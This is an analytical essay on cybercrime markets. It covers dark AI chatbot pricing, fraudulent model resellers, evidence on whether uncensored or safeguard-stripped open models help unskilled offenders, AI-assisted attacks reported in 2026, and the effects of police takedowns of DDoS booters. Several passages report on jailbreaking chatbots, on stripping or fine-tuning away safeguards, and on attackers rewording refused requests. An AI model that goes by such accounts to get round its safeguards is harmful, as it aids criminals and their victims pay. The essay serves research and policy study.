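WormGPT 4 costs $50 a month. If a buyer would use it for 20 hours a month, and setting up a free model would take two hours that the buyer values at $10 each, then s = $20. Subscribing is then cheaper if 50 < 20r + 20, that is, if the computer costs more than $1.50 an hour. The table repeats this calculation for the longer plans, also assuming 20 hours a month.

| Plan | Fee | Hours of use | Subscribing is cheaper if rent exceeds |
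|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One month | $50 | 20 | $1.50 an hour |
| One year | $175 | 240 | $0.65 an hour |
| Lifetime, if the service lasts two years | $220 | 480 | $0.42 an hour |
| Lifetime, if the service closes after three months | $220 | 60 | $3.33 an hour |

The long plans look like bargains only if the service stays in operation, and a buyer may also pay and get nothing. If three payments in ten fail, as they did for Lin and colleagues, a buyer spends about $71 on average to get one working month. The threshold then rises from $1.50 to $2.57 an hour, so running a free model is the better choice at a wider range of rents.

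Computing costs are also falling. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. Much of this can come from smaller models that do the work of larger ones, so the price of renting a particular computer may fall much more slowly. At that rate, if the buyer's 20 hours of computing cost $30 today, the same results a year from now would cost about $2.30. The first month would then cost about $22 including set-up, and each later month about $2.30.

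At that point, computing hardly affects the decision, because the buyer's time makes up about 90% of the first month's cost. A seller who wants to keep charging $50 has to offer something else. A buyer who already owns a good gaming computer is close to this position today. But sellers' costs fall too, so they can cut their fees. Buyers who always want the newest model will save less, because the estimate is for a fixed level of performance.

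The same calculation helps explain why stolen accounts are attractive. A $6-a-month account costs less than the $20 of time needed to set up a free model, so it would be the better deal in the first month even if computing were free. A $200 subscription at a 70% discount still costs $60, and the buyer would do better with a free model if computing rented for less than $2 an hour and the model was good enough for the job.

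According to 凤凰网, the Google team also told the Financial Times that some groups break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there at the victim's expense. Free model files are useful to these groups, but a subscription would save them very little because they don't pay for the servers.

Anonymity is harder to price. Many services advertise it, but customers have to trust an operator who can read every request. In 2024, for example, 404 Media reported on users' prompts in data that hackers had taken from Muah.AI. A model on the buyer's own computer doesn't send requests to anyone, so buyers who want anonymity and understand how subscriptions work have a reason to avoid them.

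### Is there a going rate?

Dark AI services fail the price test. Sellers compete on price, and EscapeGPT's seller advertised it as cheaper and better than WormGPT. But "uncensored AI" isn't a standard product. Buyers usually don't know which model a service uses, and in 2023 a high price didn't indicate quality.

Resold access to commercial models comes closer, because a month of Claude or a million words from GPT-5 is a standard product with an official price. Discounts still range from 70% to 97%, and a buyer pays ten times as much at 70% off as at 97% off. Some of this difference may reflect how long an account is likely to last, and some may be fraud.

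*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, shows how serious that fraud can be. It found 17 resellers through the computer code behind 187 academic papers. Most of the researchers who used them worked in places such as China, where the official services are restricted. The audit took eight models from each of three resellers and compared their answers to test questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers did not match those of the model the reseller claimed to sell.

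One reseller charged 9% more than OpenAI for what it called GPT-4o-mini, but the answers matched a small version of Qwen that is free to download. Two others sold what they called GPT-5, but the answers matched another small open model. The second match is less certain because the supposed GPT-5 did only slightly worse than the real one on hard mathematics problems, which would be surprising for such a small model.

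Across the 24 cases, Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a reseller's price and the loss of accuracy, although a sample this small would reveal only a strong one. They compare the trade to what economists call a market for lemons, where buyers can't tell good products from bad. Buyers then won't pay extra for quality, and honest sellers struggle to cover their costs. Four of the 17 resellers had closed by the time the paper was finished. Some websites now test whether a reseller is selling the real model, which may eventually make honest sellers easier to find.

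These resellers' customers included academics who could have run such tests themselves. Someone who buys a criminal chatbot on Telegram probably has less chance of checking it and nobody to complain to. The trade in dark AI services therefore consists mostly of rebranded products, with some outright scams and a few products that work. The trade in commercial accounts is larger and more competitive, and its product is at least standard in principle.

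Model hubs give dishonest sellers a free product to pass off as something better, but they also limit what sellers can charge. Lin and colleagues found a Hack Forums member who shared a script and a list of four free models for building a private "DarkGPT". Customers who follow those instructions have less reason to pay for a service called DarkGPT.

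## Do shared models let unskilled people commit crimes they could not commit before?

A forum member who follows the instructions for building a private "DarkGPT" gets a chatbot that seldom refuses anything. To pass the skill test, the chatbot must also let its owner commit a crime that used to be too difficult for them. Laboratory tests measure what a model can do when researchers run it, forum discussions show what offenders try, and investigations of actual attacks sometimes show what offenders achieve. These three kinds of evidence support somewhat different conclusions.

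### Willingness and knowledge

Removing a model's safeguards makes it more willing to help with crime but doesn't add to its knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured willingness and knowledge separately in two families of open-weight models. It tested knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, and willingness with 516 requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares each original model with whichever of its stripped versions answered the most requests. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

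| Model | Correct answers, original | Correct answers, stripped | Harmful requests answered, original | Harmful requests answered, stripped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 36% | 3% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 46% | 1% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 58% | 12% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 62% | 5% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 53% | 21% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63% | 64% | 21% | 99% |

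Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's accuracy, a, by the share of harmful requests it answers, c, to estimate its "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference between the stripped model and the original:

gap = (a × c, stripped) − (a × c, original)

For the 8B Llama, the gap is 0.46 × 0.98 − 0.46 × 0.01, or about 0.45. For the 1B Llama, it is only 0.24. Larger models tend to have wider gaps because they contain more knowledge that becomes available when their safeguards are removed.

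The formula probably scores the small models too high. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would get 25% right. The 1B Llama scored only 36%, yet its stripped version answered 71% of the harmful requests. Many of those answers must have been poor, and beginners are the least able to recognize the poor ones.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe their measure as a proxy, since a model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on dangerous ones. A quiz also can't show whether a person could carry out the model's advice. The models they tested are now old, but an uncensored version from a hub is probably still about as knowledgeable as the original release.

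Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards by accident. When the researchers fine-tuned the 8B Llama on harmless examples, the share of cyberattack requests it answered rose from 1% to between 72% and 84%. Some ordinary fine-tuned models on the hubs may therefore be nearly as compliant as those labelled "uncensored".

### What forum members did with AI

Hughes and colleagues looked for signs that offenders had benefited from models like these. They searched their collection of underground forum posts for AI-related terms and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Two researchers read a sample of 3,203 threads closely, and one of them read over 20,000 more discussions.

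An AI model had picked 2,603 of the 3,203 threads because they seemed to be about coding with AI. The researchers added the other 600, chosen at random or by topic, to make the sample more representative. Since four-fifths of the threads were picked for AI-assisted coding, the sample should have been a good place to find beginners who had used AI to write malware.

Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence of beginners successfully using dark AI services to learn hacking or build working tools. Members often asked for free access and speculated about how the services would change hacking. Some posted excitedly that a chatbot would discuss illegal subjects, though its answers were mostly very general. Others complained that it could not produce usable code without a lot of expert guidance.

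From early 2024, members talked less about dark AI and more about jailbreaking mainstream chatbots. By the end of that year jailbreaks had become hard to find, and most stopped working within days or a week. Members then began to share jailbreaks for open models that they could run offline. These jailbreaks keep working because the developer can't update a copy on somebody else's computer. But the offline models needed powerful hardware, and members found them slower and generally much weaker than commercial ones.

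The study's most direct evidence about model hubs is that most members who adopted AI used commercial products, which often refused their requests, even though permissive models were free and easy to find. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards cause enough trouble to keep beginners from misusing chatbots on a large scale, though determined users can get round them. If they are right, a permissive open model could become much more attractive once it is nearly as good as a commercial one.

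Members who could already program benefited more. They used chatbots to write routine code and explain error messages instead of searching the web, as they had before. One member had tried ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote a script that worked the first time. Many of the success stories came from members' day jobs or legal hobbies. Several members warned that people who don't understand code can't tell which part is broken or explain to the chatbot what to fix.

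The researchers found no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new vulnerability or make malware harder to detect. They also found no market for AI tools that would run a booter, manage a botnet or handle cash-out.

AI had made more difference to schemes that earn very little from each attempt. Members used it to fill websites with text that would attract advertising revenue, run social media bots and write e-books for sale. These schemes, some of which are not crimes, typically brought in a few hundred dollars a week at best and still required a lot of copying, pasting and editing. Members who ran spam websites complained that Google's AI summaries were taking away their visitors.

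An obvious weakness of the study is that people with a profitable method may keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that somebody on these forums would normally start selling such a method, or at least a guide to it. This argument is convincing for open forums, where members sell almost anything that works, but less so for professional groups that recruit by invitation and have no reason to advertise. The researchers accept that they can't see such groups, or forum members who have moved to private channels.

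### Why a willing chatbot adds so little

Before chatbots, beginners could already buy working scripts, website templates and fraud instructions on forums, or get them free once they had become less effective. Other people had already tested these products, whereas a chatbot gives the beginner new, untested code to debug. Hughes and colleagues therefore argue that ready-made tools had already removed most of the technical barrier. A beginner with a chatbot should be compared with a beginner who has a downloaded script, as most beginners do.

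Programming is also a small part of running a criminal service, which requires finding customers, keeping servers online, avoiding bans and getting paid. The leak of the Zeus banking malware did not increase the number of domains under attack at any one time, possibly because thieves still had too few money mules. A chatbot that writes better scripts doesn't remove that kind of bottleneck.

Hughes and colleagues' second explanation is about how people become offenders. Newcomers join forums for company and status as well as information, and they learn by watching and questioning more experienced members. Many members take pride in technical skill and look down on those who rely on other people's tools. Members disagreed about whether using AI was a lazy shortcut or a new skill, but in either case a private conversation with a chatbot can't earn a newcomer a reputation.

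The forum guides that Lin and colleagues found seem at first to contradict this account, because in some of them skilled members gave beginners instructions and scripts for replacing paid services such as WormGPT and FraudGPT with a model on their own computer. Only 32 of the 16,106 listings the researchers collected concerned uncensored models. Twelve of those were guides, which gave recommendations or instructions instead of advertising a product, and together they recommended 60 different models.

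The guides fit Hughes and colleagues' explanation well, because in them experienced members teach newcomers. The hubs can help because readers don't need to know how to remove safeguards when somebody else has already done it and uploaded the result. This shows that unskilled people can obtain an uncensored chatbot, but not that they can commit a crime with it, because neither study tracked what readers did next. Twelve listings are also very few for three large forums, although a single good guide could serve thousands of readers.

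### How much has changed since 2025?

The forum data end in December 2025, and open models have improved a lot since then. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them in mid-2026 on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest required ten or more years in the field. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

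AISI also had the models attempt a complete 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 completed about 11 steps on average, getting as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. An attempt cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would probably be harder to attack.

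Other assessments also find that open models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October 2026, based on GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in most of 2025.

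Even with a constant lag, open models improve rapidly because closed models keep improving. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared. If open models stay six or seven months behind, they should reach that level around the end of 2026. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether they will.

Safeguards on open models have not kept up with their capabilities. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This makes uncensored versions less important, at least for hacking, because offenders don't need a hobbyist's modified copy when the developer's own release complies with their requests. A hub may still be the easiest place to download the original.

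These improvements weaken one of the forum members' main complaints about open models, that they were much worse than commercial ones. The complaint about hardware remains, since the best open models need far more computing power than most people have at home. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card are about a year behind the best models, and sometimes less. By that estimate, a good home model in late 2026 is about as capable as the commercial models that forum members were using in late 2025, and beginners achieved little with those.

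This comparison is rough because it concerns general ability rather than hacking, and because the commercial models had safeguards that a home model may lack. The way people use AI has also changed. Most forum members asked a chatbot for code and then had to run and fix it themselves. An AI agent runs commands, reads the results and decides what to try next, so its user may need to understand much less. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of agents for running criminal operations, so their conclusions are strong evidence about chatbots up to 2025 but weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

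Security agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Uren (2026) agrees in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, and adds that freely available models make it pointless to argue about restricting closed ones. By contrast, the message to industry in *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the University of Edinburgh's summary of a study by Hughes and colleagues, was "don't panic yet". The agencies and the study could both be right, because the agencies were mainly telling organisations to prepare for future threats, while the study describes what had happened by the end of 2025.

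### Attacks documented in 2026

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database, lists 80 reported AI-assisted attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself, instead of only assisting a person, in 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%). The database includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up, so part of the increase may reflect greater interest in the subject. But greater interest alone would not easily explain why the share of attacks partly carried out by AI nearly tripled.

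The database names the AI model in only 119 of its 289 cases since 2023. This makes it difficult to say how often offenders use open models, let alone how often they get them from a hub.

The clearest case involving an open-weight family is an attack on a European telecom company. Mascellino (2026), in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, reports that the attacker used an agent based on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek releases its models for download but also runs them as an online service, so an attacker can use one without a hub. The agent was also jailbroken, which would hardly have been necessary if the attacker had downloaded an uncensored version.

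A group of ransomware affiliates, who break into companies and share the ransom with the gang that supplies the malware, accidentally exposed a server that held their records. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that they targeted an estimated 62 organisations. Their AI agents used commercial models through the OpenRouter service and exchanged 8,257 messages in 133 sessions. A person wrote the instructions for each victim and reviewed every step.

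These were experienced criminals. The operator, who apparently speaks Russian, also provided infrastructure to other ransomware groups. Reused passwords helped them most in spreading through victims' networks. In one case, a single password opened the company's remote access, servers, backups and security software. When a model refused a request, the operator usually reworded the request instead of switching to another model. Although they regularly met refusals, even these professionals evidently saw little reason to look for an uncensored model.

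Other cases show how much one attacker can now do. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that an intruder at an internet provider planted remote-control code on three servers within 13 minutes. Microsoft linked the attack to the tool CyberStrikeAI. Cimpanu's *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (2026) reports that another attacker stole more than 50,000 passwords, keys and similar secrets from over 400 organisations.

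Speed and scale are different from skill, however. A competent attacker who hits ten times as many targets has become more dangerous, but could already attack people before. Some of these attackers clearly had technical ability. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes people who built their own agent to find badly protected AI models and take them over. They then used the models to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Like the groups that run models on hacked servers, they avoided paying for computing power.

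The database does include a few people who seem to have been unskilled. Its entries for early 2025 include a "novice" malware builder and a "no-code" ransomware service, and it classes AI use in both as confirmed. Two more entries concern teenagers who attacked Japanese companies, but AI use in those cases is only suspected. These entries are a reason not to read Hughes and colleagues as saying that no beginner has ever benefited. But they don't show that the beginners needed AI rather than a ready-made script, or that any of them used an open model.

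### The answer depends on the crime

Making sexual images of real people is the clearest example of a crime that unskilled people can now commit. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only a convincing picture and a way to send it, and image generators and adapters have removed most of the skill once needed to make the picture. Hughes and colleagues consider harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effects on traditional cybercrime.

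The hubs' share of the responsibility is harder to determine. They supply the adapters and the permissive image models, and some "nudification" services may be built on the same models. But Grok gave ordinary users the same ability without a hub. Hughes and colleagues distinguish a model that takes effort to adapt from one that makes harmful images immediately for anyone. Most hub models are in between, since users have to install a program and choose the right files but don't have to train anything.

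AI removes the language barrier in fraud. A person who writes poor English can now send fluent messages to victims in English-speaking countries. Mainstream chatbots are usually enough for this, because a request for a friendly message doesn't look criminal. Uncensored models help more with openly fraudulent requests, such as one for a phishing email that imitates a particular bank.

Writing is only one stage of a fraud, however. One forum member described a business selling sexual content under a false identity, with a deepfaked face, a cloned voice and, occasionally, a live video call. This person had first invested in a computer and software and worked at it for some time. Another member had seen people run a model on their own computers, give it a profile, photographs and videos, and let it talk to victims by itself. This worked until someone asked a complicated question. It is one of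 the few descriptions of offenders using what was probably an open model.

Romance fraudsters also complained that these methods had become so common that victims were suspicious, and that some potential victims now preferred to talk to chatbots. One member guessed that if 5,000 people tried to copy a successful AI "influencer", 4,995 would fail. Shared models therefore give unskilled people the ability to write fraudulent messages and perhaps to impersonate others, but not to win a victim's trust or collect the money.

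The evidence that shared models help unskilled people write malicious code is weaker. In early 2025 a forum member posted instructions for using DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, to disguise malware from antivirus software. Another member replied that security analysts would have little trouble with such malware. Few of the uncensored models on Hugging Face are meant for hacking. Of the 11,598 that Lin and colleagues studied, 413 were advertised for offensive cybersecurity and 3,446 for sexual role-play.

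A more worrying possibility is that skilled people will use open models to make products for unskilled ones. When a developer fixes a flaw, the fix is sometimes public before users receive it, and an attacker can study it to work out how to exploit the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Someone who did this for profit could sell the result many times, as the creator of the Blackhole exploit kit did. An open model would then lower the skill required for crime through an ordinary crimeware market. A study of beginners using chatbots would miss this effect, because the buyers would not need to use AI.

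In network intrusion, AI has so far mostly helped people who were already skilled do more. There is still no clear case of a beginner breaking into a company's network with a model from a hub. That could change sooner for intrusion than for other crimes, because an agent that can plan and carry out an attack replaces more of the user's knowledge than a chatbot that writes code. In AISI's simulated network, the best open model of June 2026 completed about a third of the attack. Only a skilled user could have continued from there.

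## What did takedowns, arrests and warnings do to the DDoS-for-hire market?

Researchers have measured booters, the websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, better than any other crimeware business, partly because outsiders can record the attack traffic. Police have also acted against booters in several ways since 2015, so researchers can compare the results.

### A business for beginners

Booter subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and about $20 buys a month of unlimited use. A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes and can overwhelm a home connection or an unprotected website. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions teenagers who disrupt online exams at school and gamers who knock opponents offline. Many customers wrongly believe using booters is legal. Most booters earn very little, though one, vDOS, reportedly made more than $600,000 in two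 years.

Many attacks use reflection. The booter sends a small request to a badly configured server, called a reflector, and forges the return address so that the server sends its much larger reply to the victim. Booters also sell direct attacks, some of them from botnets.

In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues bought attacks on their own network from four booters. Basic plans cost $8–20 and premium plans $89–250. One premium plan was advertised at 80 gigabits per second or more but peaked at about 20. It used the same reflectors as that booter's $20 plan but sent requests faster. The basic plans reached up to 7 gigabits per second, still far more than a home connection can handle.

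Smaller booters often run a website and find customers, then resell attacks carried out by larger booters' servers. Vu and colleagues found that automated orders kept reaching booters after police had seized them, and that 97% of these orders went to ten suppliers. By the booters' own figures, two of them carried out more than half of all attacks. Because the market depends on so few suppliers, it should be easy to disrupt.

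### Comparing attacks with what was expected

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of records from decoy reflectors, which are computers set up to look like badly configured servers. When a booter tries to use a decoy in an attack, the decoy records the victim's address but doesn't pass on the traffic. Each week, the researchers also recorded the running totals of attacks that many booters display to attract customers. Operators could invent these totals, but the ten busiest booters' figures varied as real counts do and fell at the same times as the decoys' counts.

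The researchers then modelled the number of attacks per week from June 2016 to April 2019. In simplified form, the model is

log(expected attacks) = a + b × t + m + c × D

Here a is a constant, t is the number of weeks since the start, and m adjusts for the time of year, including Easter, because attacks increase in school holidays. D is 1 in weeks when an intervention may have had an effect and 0 otherwise. The estimate of b was 0.010, so attacks normally grew by about 1% a week. For a set of seizures in December 2018, c was −0.393. Since e to the power of −0.393 is about 0.68, attacks were 32% below the expected level.

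The table lists all five events that coincided with a significant fall in attacks. The last column is the size of each fall multiplied by its length, which gives the number of weeks' worth of attacks that did not happen.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks avoided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
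| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing in the Mirai case, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The researchers first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction, and then linked them to events in the news. They had about a dozen events to choose from, so they could easily have linked one to a fall that had some other cause.

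The Mirai sentencing coincided with the deepest fall in the table but may not have caused it. Attacks fell further in Poland (47%) than in the United States (31%), where the case took place. Other court cases had no visible effect, including the two-year sentence for the operator of a booter called Titanium Stresser. Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases have no consistent effect, and suspect that something else was disrupting the market in October 2018.

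Arrests did no better. In *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021) counted 45 arrests in five campaigns. Three of the campaigns, with 38 of the arrests, had no significant effect on attacks. In the other two, police also took major booters offline. The nine booter operators the researchers interviewed seldom paid attention to court cases and assumed that people who got caught had made avoidable mistakes. Operators outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe, and one customer assured others in a chat channel that "The FBI has no control over France".

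Webstresser was the most popular booter when police shut it down and arrested its alleged administrators. Several smaller booters that apparently resold its attacks disappeared at about the same time. Even so, attacks did not fall until two weeks later and stayed down for three weeks, so customers and resellers evidently had little trouble finding another supplier. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

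Hack Forums closed its booter section after an FBI agent telephoned the forum's owner. Sellers lost a place to advertise and customers lost a place to compare services, though the closure did not take any booter offline. It had the longest-lasting effect in the table and took very little police work. However, some sellers and customers may have been avoiding attention anyway, because Israeli police had arrested the two alleged operators of vDOS seven weeks before the closure and a Mirai botnet had disrupted Twitter and Netflix a week before it.

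### Two views of December 2018

On 19 December 2018, the FBI announced three arrests and the seizure of 15 domains, or web addresses. Several of the domains were duplicates or already inactive, so only seven booters went offline at once. These included two of the three largest, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Attacks did not start to grow again until March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

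Kopp and colleagues studied the same seizures using traffic records from two internet providers and an exchange point, where networks pass traffic to one another. In the 30 days after the seizures, the exchange point carried 23% as many requests to one type of reflector as in the 30 days before. But they found no significant fall in traffic from reflectors to victims or in the number of systems under attack. They concluded that seizing websites does not help victims, because the reflectors stay online for others to use.

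The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Requests to reflectors, which decoy reflectors record, fell sharply in both studies. The decoy data may therefore overstate the benefit to victims, though the booters' own totals fell too. Kopp and colleagues probably understated the benefit. They counted a system as under attack only if the attack exceeded 1 gigabit per second, used one specific protocol and involved more than ten reflectors. They also had only four months of data, so they could not adjust for the time of year. If attacks usually increase around Christmas, an unchanged number would be an improvement.

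Decoys also can't detect direct attacks by botnets. From March 2019 the booters' own totals grew while the decoys recorded little growth. Collier and colleagues attribute this to a move from reflection to direct attacks. Anyone who had only the decoy data could have mistaken this displacement for a lasting success.

### Warnings in the search results

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid Google to show adverts to people in the United Kingdom who searched for booters. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) reports that in January 2018 Google displayed the adverts about 12,700 times and people clicked on them 517 times.

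Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, indexed to 100 for each country in June 2016. In 2017 the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the advertising campaign, the slope rose to 6.8 for the United States and fell to −0.1 for Britain. Growth in attacks on British targets stopped and did not resume until August, a month or two after the adverts ended.

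Attacks on British targets stopped growing but did not fall, which is consistent with the adverts discouraging newcomers but not existing customers. Someone still searching for a booter has not yet paid for one and may not know that attacks are illegal. Regular customers can go directly to the booter's website without seeing the advert, and they have probably already found an excuse for what they do. This explanation is plausible, but nobody tracked what people did after seeing the adverts. A British court also sentenced a man in the vDOS case just as the campaign began. Attacks on Britain were 20% below the expected level for three weeks afterwards, which is too short a time to explain six months without growth.

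Police in other countries copied the idea. Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven campaigns from 2021 and 2022 in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden, and used six other European countries for comparison. Their method, difference-in-differences, estimates the effect as

effect = (change in countries with adverts) − (change in countries without adverts)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new attack method. The data covered about two million attacks. The results were mixed, and the researchers concluded that the campaigns were not clearly effective in the short term.

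The campaigns may have had an effect too small to detect. In the leaked records of one booter, only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If the adverts had persuaded one in five Dutch attackers to stop, attacks on Dutch targets would have fallen by only about 10%, and the weekly numbers vary by much more than that. Google also ended the Norwegian campaign early because it supposedly broke the company's advertising rules. Still, only Britain has had a clear success, and the evidence for it comes from a single campaign.

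### Half the booters in one day

Operation PowerOFF is an international police campaign against booters. On 14 December 2022, police took down 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. They arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. In a second wave on 5 May 2023, they seized 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had lost a domain in December.

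The NCA also set up fake booters. People who registered on these sites saw a warning instead of a menu of attacks, and the police later visited a few of them. The fake sites had about 7,000 visits in the two months around the first wave, but most of the interest lasted only about a week. The NCA revealed the sites in March 2023, partly to make customers wonder whether the police also ran the next booter they found.

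Before the seizures, Vu and colleagues helped the police by testing and ranking booters. Afterwards, they hosted the page with the police notice that anyone trying to visit a seized site saw, which let them count the visitors. They also checked every week which booters were working and followed the booters' Telegram channels.

Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back, in a median of 42 hours. But the sites that returned after the first wave had 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, even though most had nearly the same name.

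Sites came back faster than their customers did. An operator who still had the software needed only a new domain, and in the second wave the median time from registering a domain to having a working site on it was two hours. Customers had to find the new address. Operators announced it on Telegram, but many customers evidently did not see or trust the announcements. A major directory of booters shut down after the first wave, and searches for booters increasingly led to news about seizures. Customers who did find a site often had to open a new account, without knowing whether they were dealing with the old operator, an impostor or the police.

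Most of these customers were also inexperienced. About three-quarters of the visitors to seized sites tried only one of them, so they may not have known of others. Only about 2% of visits came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the user's address, and none came through Tor, the anonymity network that people use to reach drug markets. Customers can use a booter without technical skill, but they have to know where to buy, and the seizures made some of that knowledge out of date.

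### A fall of six weeks at most

Vu and colleagues measured attacks using two separate networks of decoys (Hopscotch and AmpPot), alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the booters' own attack totals. Netscout's data distinguish attacks that use UDP, the type of internet traffic that reflection depends on, from attacks that use TCP, which are usually direct.

According to the researchers, attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% after the first wave, and the fall lasted at most about six weeks. The table converts their models' coefficients into percentages in the same way as for the 2018 seizures. Results in brackets are not statistically significant.

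| Measure | First wave, December 2022 | Second wave, May 2023 | Christmas 2021, no seizures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopscotch decoys | −39% | (+27%) | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | −43% | (−33%) | (+24%) |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | −16% | (+3%) | −18% |
| Netscout, TCP attacks | (−1%) | (+3%) | −20% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | (0%) | (−9%) |

The first wave of seizures coincided with a significant fall in all four data sources, but its size is very uncertain. For the Hopscotch decoys, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 62%. TCP attacks barely changed in the model, which suggests that the seizures affected booters rather than denial-of-service attacks in general, many of which come from other offenders.

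The last column shows that attacks fell by about as much at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures, according to Hopscotch and Netscout. The FBI timed its 2018 operation to prevent an expected increase over the holidays, but attacks also commonly fall around Christmas. Vu and colleagues accept that their figures are an upper limit that may include a Christmas effect. They still attribute part of the 2022 fall to the seizures, because all four sources agreed that year and disagreed in 2021. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large that part was.

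The second wave was far from Christmas and had no clear effect. The AmpPot data are consistent with anything from a 58% fall to a 9% rise, and the other sources show no reduction. But the second wave was also much smaller than the first, and most of the operators it hit had already recovered from one seizure, so it can't reliably show what the first wave would have done at another time of year.

It is also impossible to tell which part of the campaign worked, because police seized domains, arrested operators, ran fake booters, bought search adverts and posted warnings on forums within a few months. The seizures probably reduced visits the most, since they affected every customer of 48 booters, while the fake sites attracted only a few thousand visits. But the fake sites may have made customers trust the returning booters less.

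### Why attacks recovered when visits did not

The two largest booters survived both waves, so by the booters' own figures, more than half of the market's capacity was never interrupted. In 2018, the largest surviving booter took over many of its rivals' customers. This time, the big booters grew no faster than before, and most of the recovery came from new small ones.

Visits and attacks also measure different things. A few committed customers can order many attacks, so the number of attacks can recover even if casual customers don't return. In May 2023, police seized some of the sites that had returned after the first wave. Visits to the returned sites fell by 70% but recovered within two weeks, which Vu and colleagues take as evidence of a smaller and more committed group of users. One subscriber, probably a reseller, apparently didn't notice that a booter had been seized, and their program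 kept sending it about 500 orders a day for six weeks.

Some changes lasted longer than six weeks. Almost half of the booters in the first wave never returned. One operator called the business "risky and unsustainable" the day after the seizures, and others tried to sell their source code or find work as programmers. On Hack Forums, the claim that using a booter is legal had become much less common than five years earlier. The seizures don't fully explain this, because police had been telling people since 2015 that it is illegal.

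Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the researchers, argues that it would be a success if booters became niche services for committed criminals rather than casual tools for teenagers. Attack counts are a poor measure of progress towards that goal, because a few heavy users can keep the total high after many light users leave. The number of first-time buyers would be a better measure, but nobody has published it.

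### Larger rounds, but no new measurements

Operation PowerOFF has continued. In December 2024 police shut down 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users for further action. In 2025 Polish police arrested four people who had allegedly run six booters and charged as little as €10 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*).

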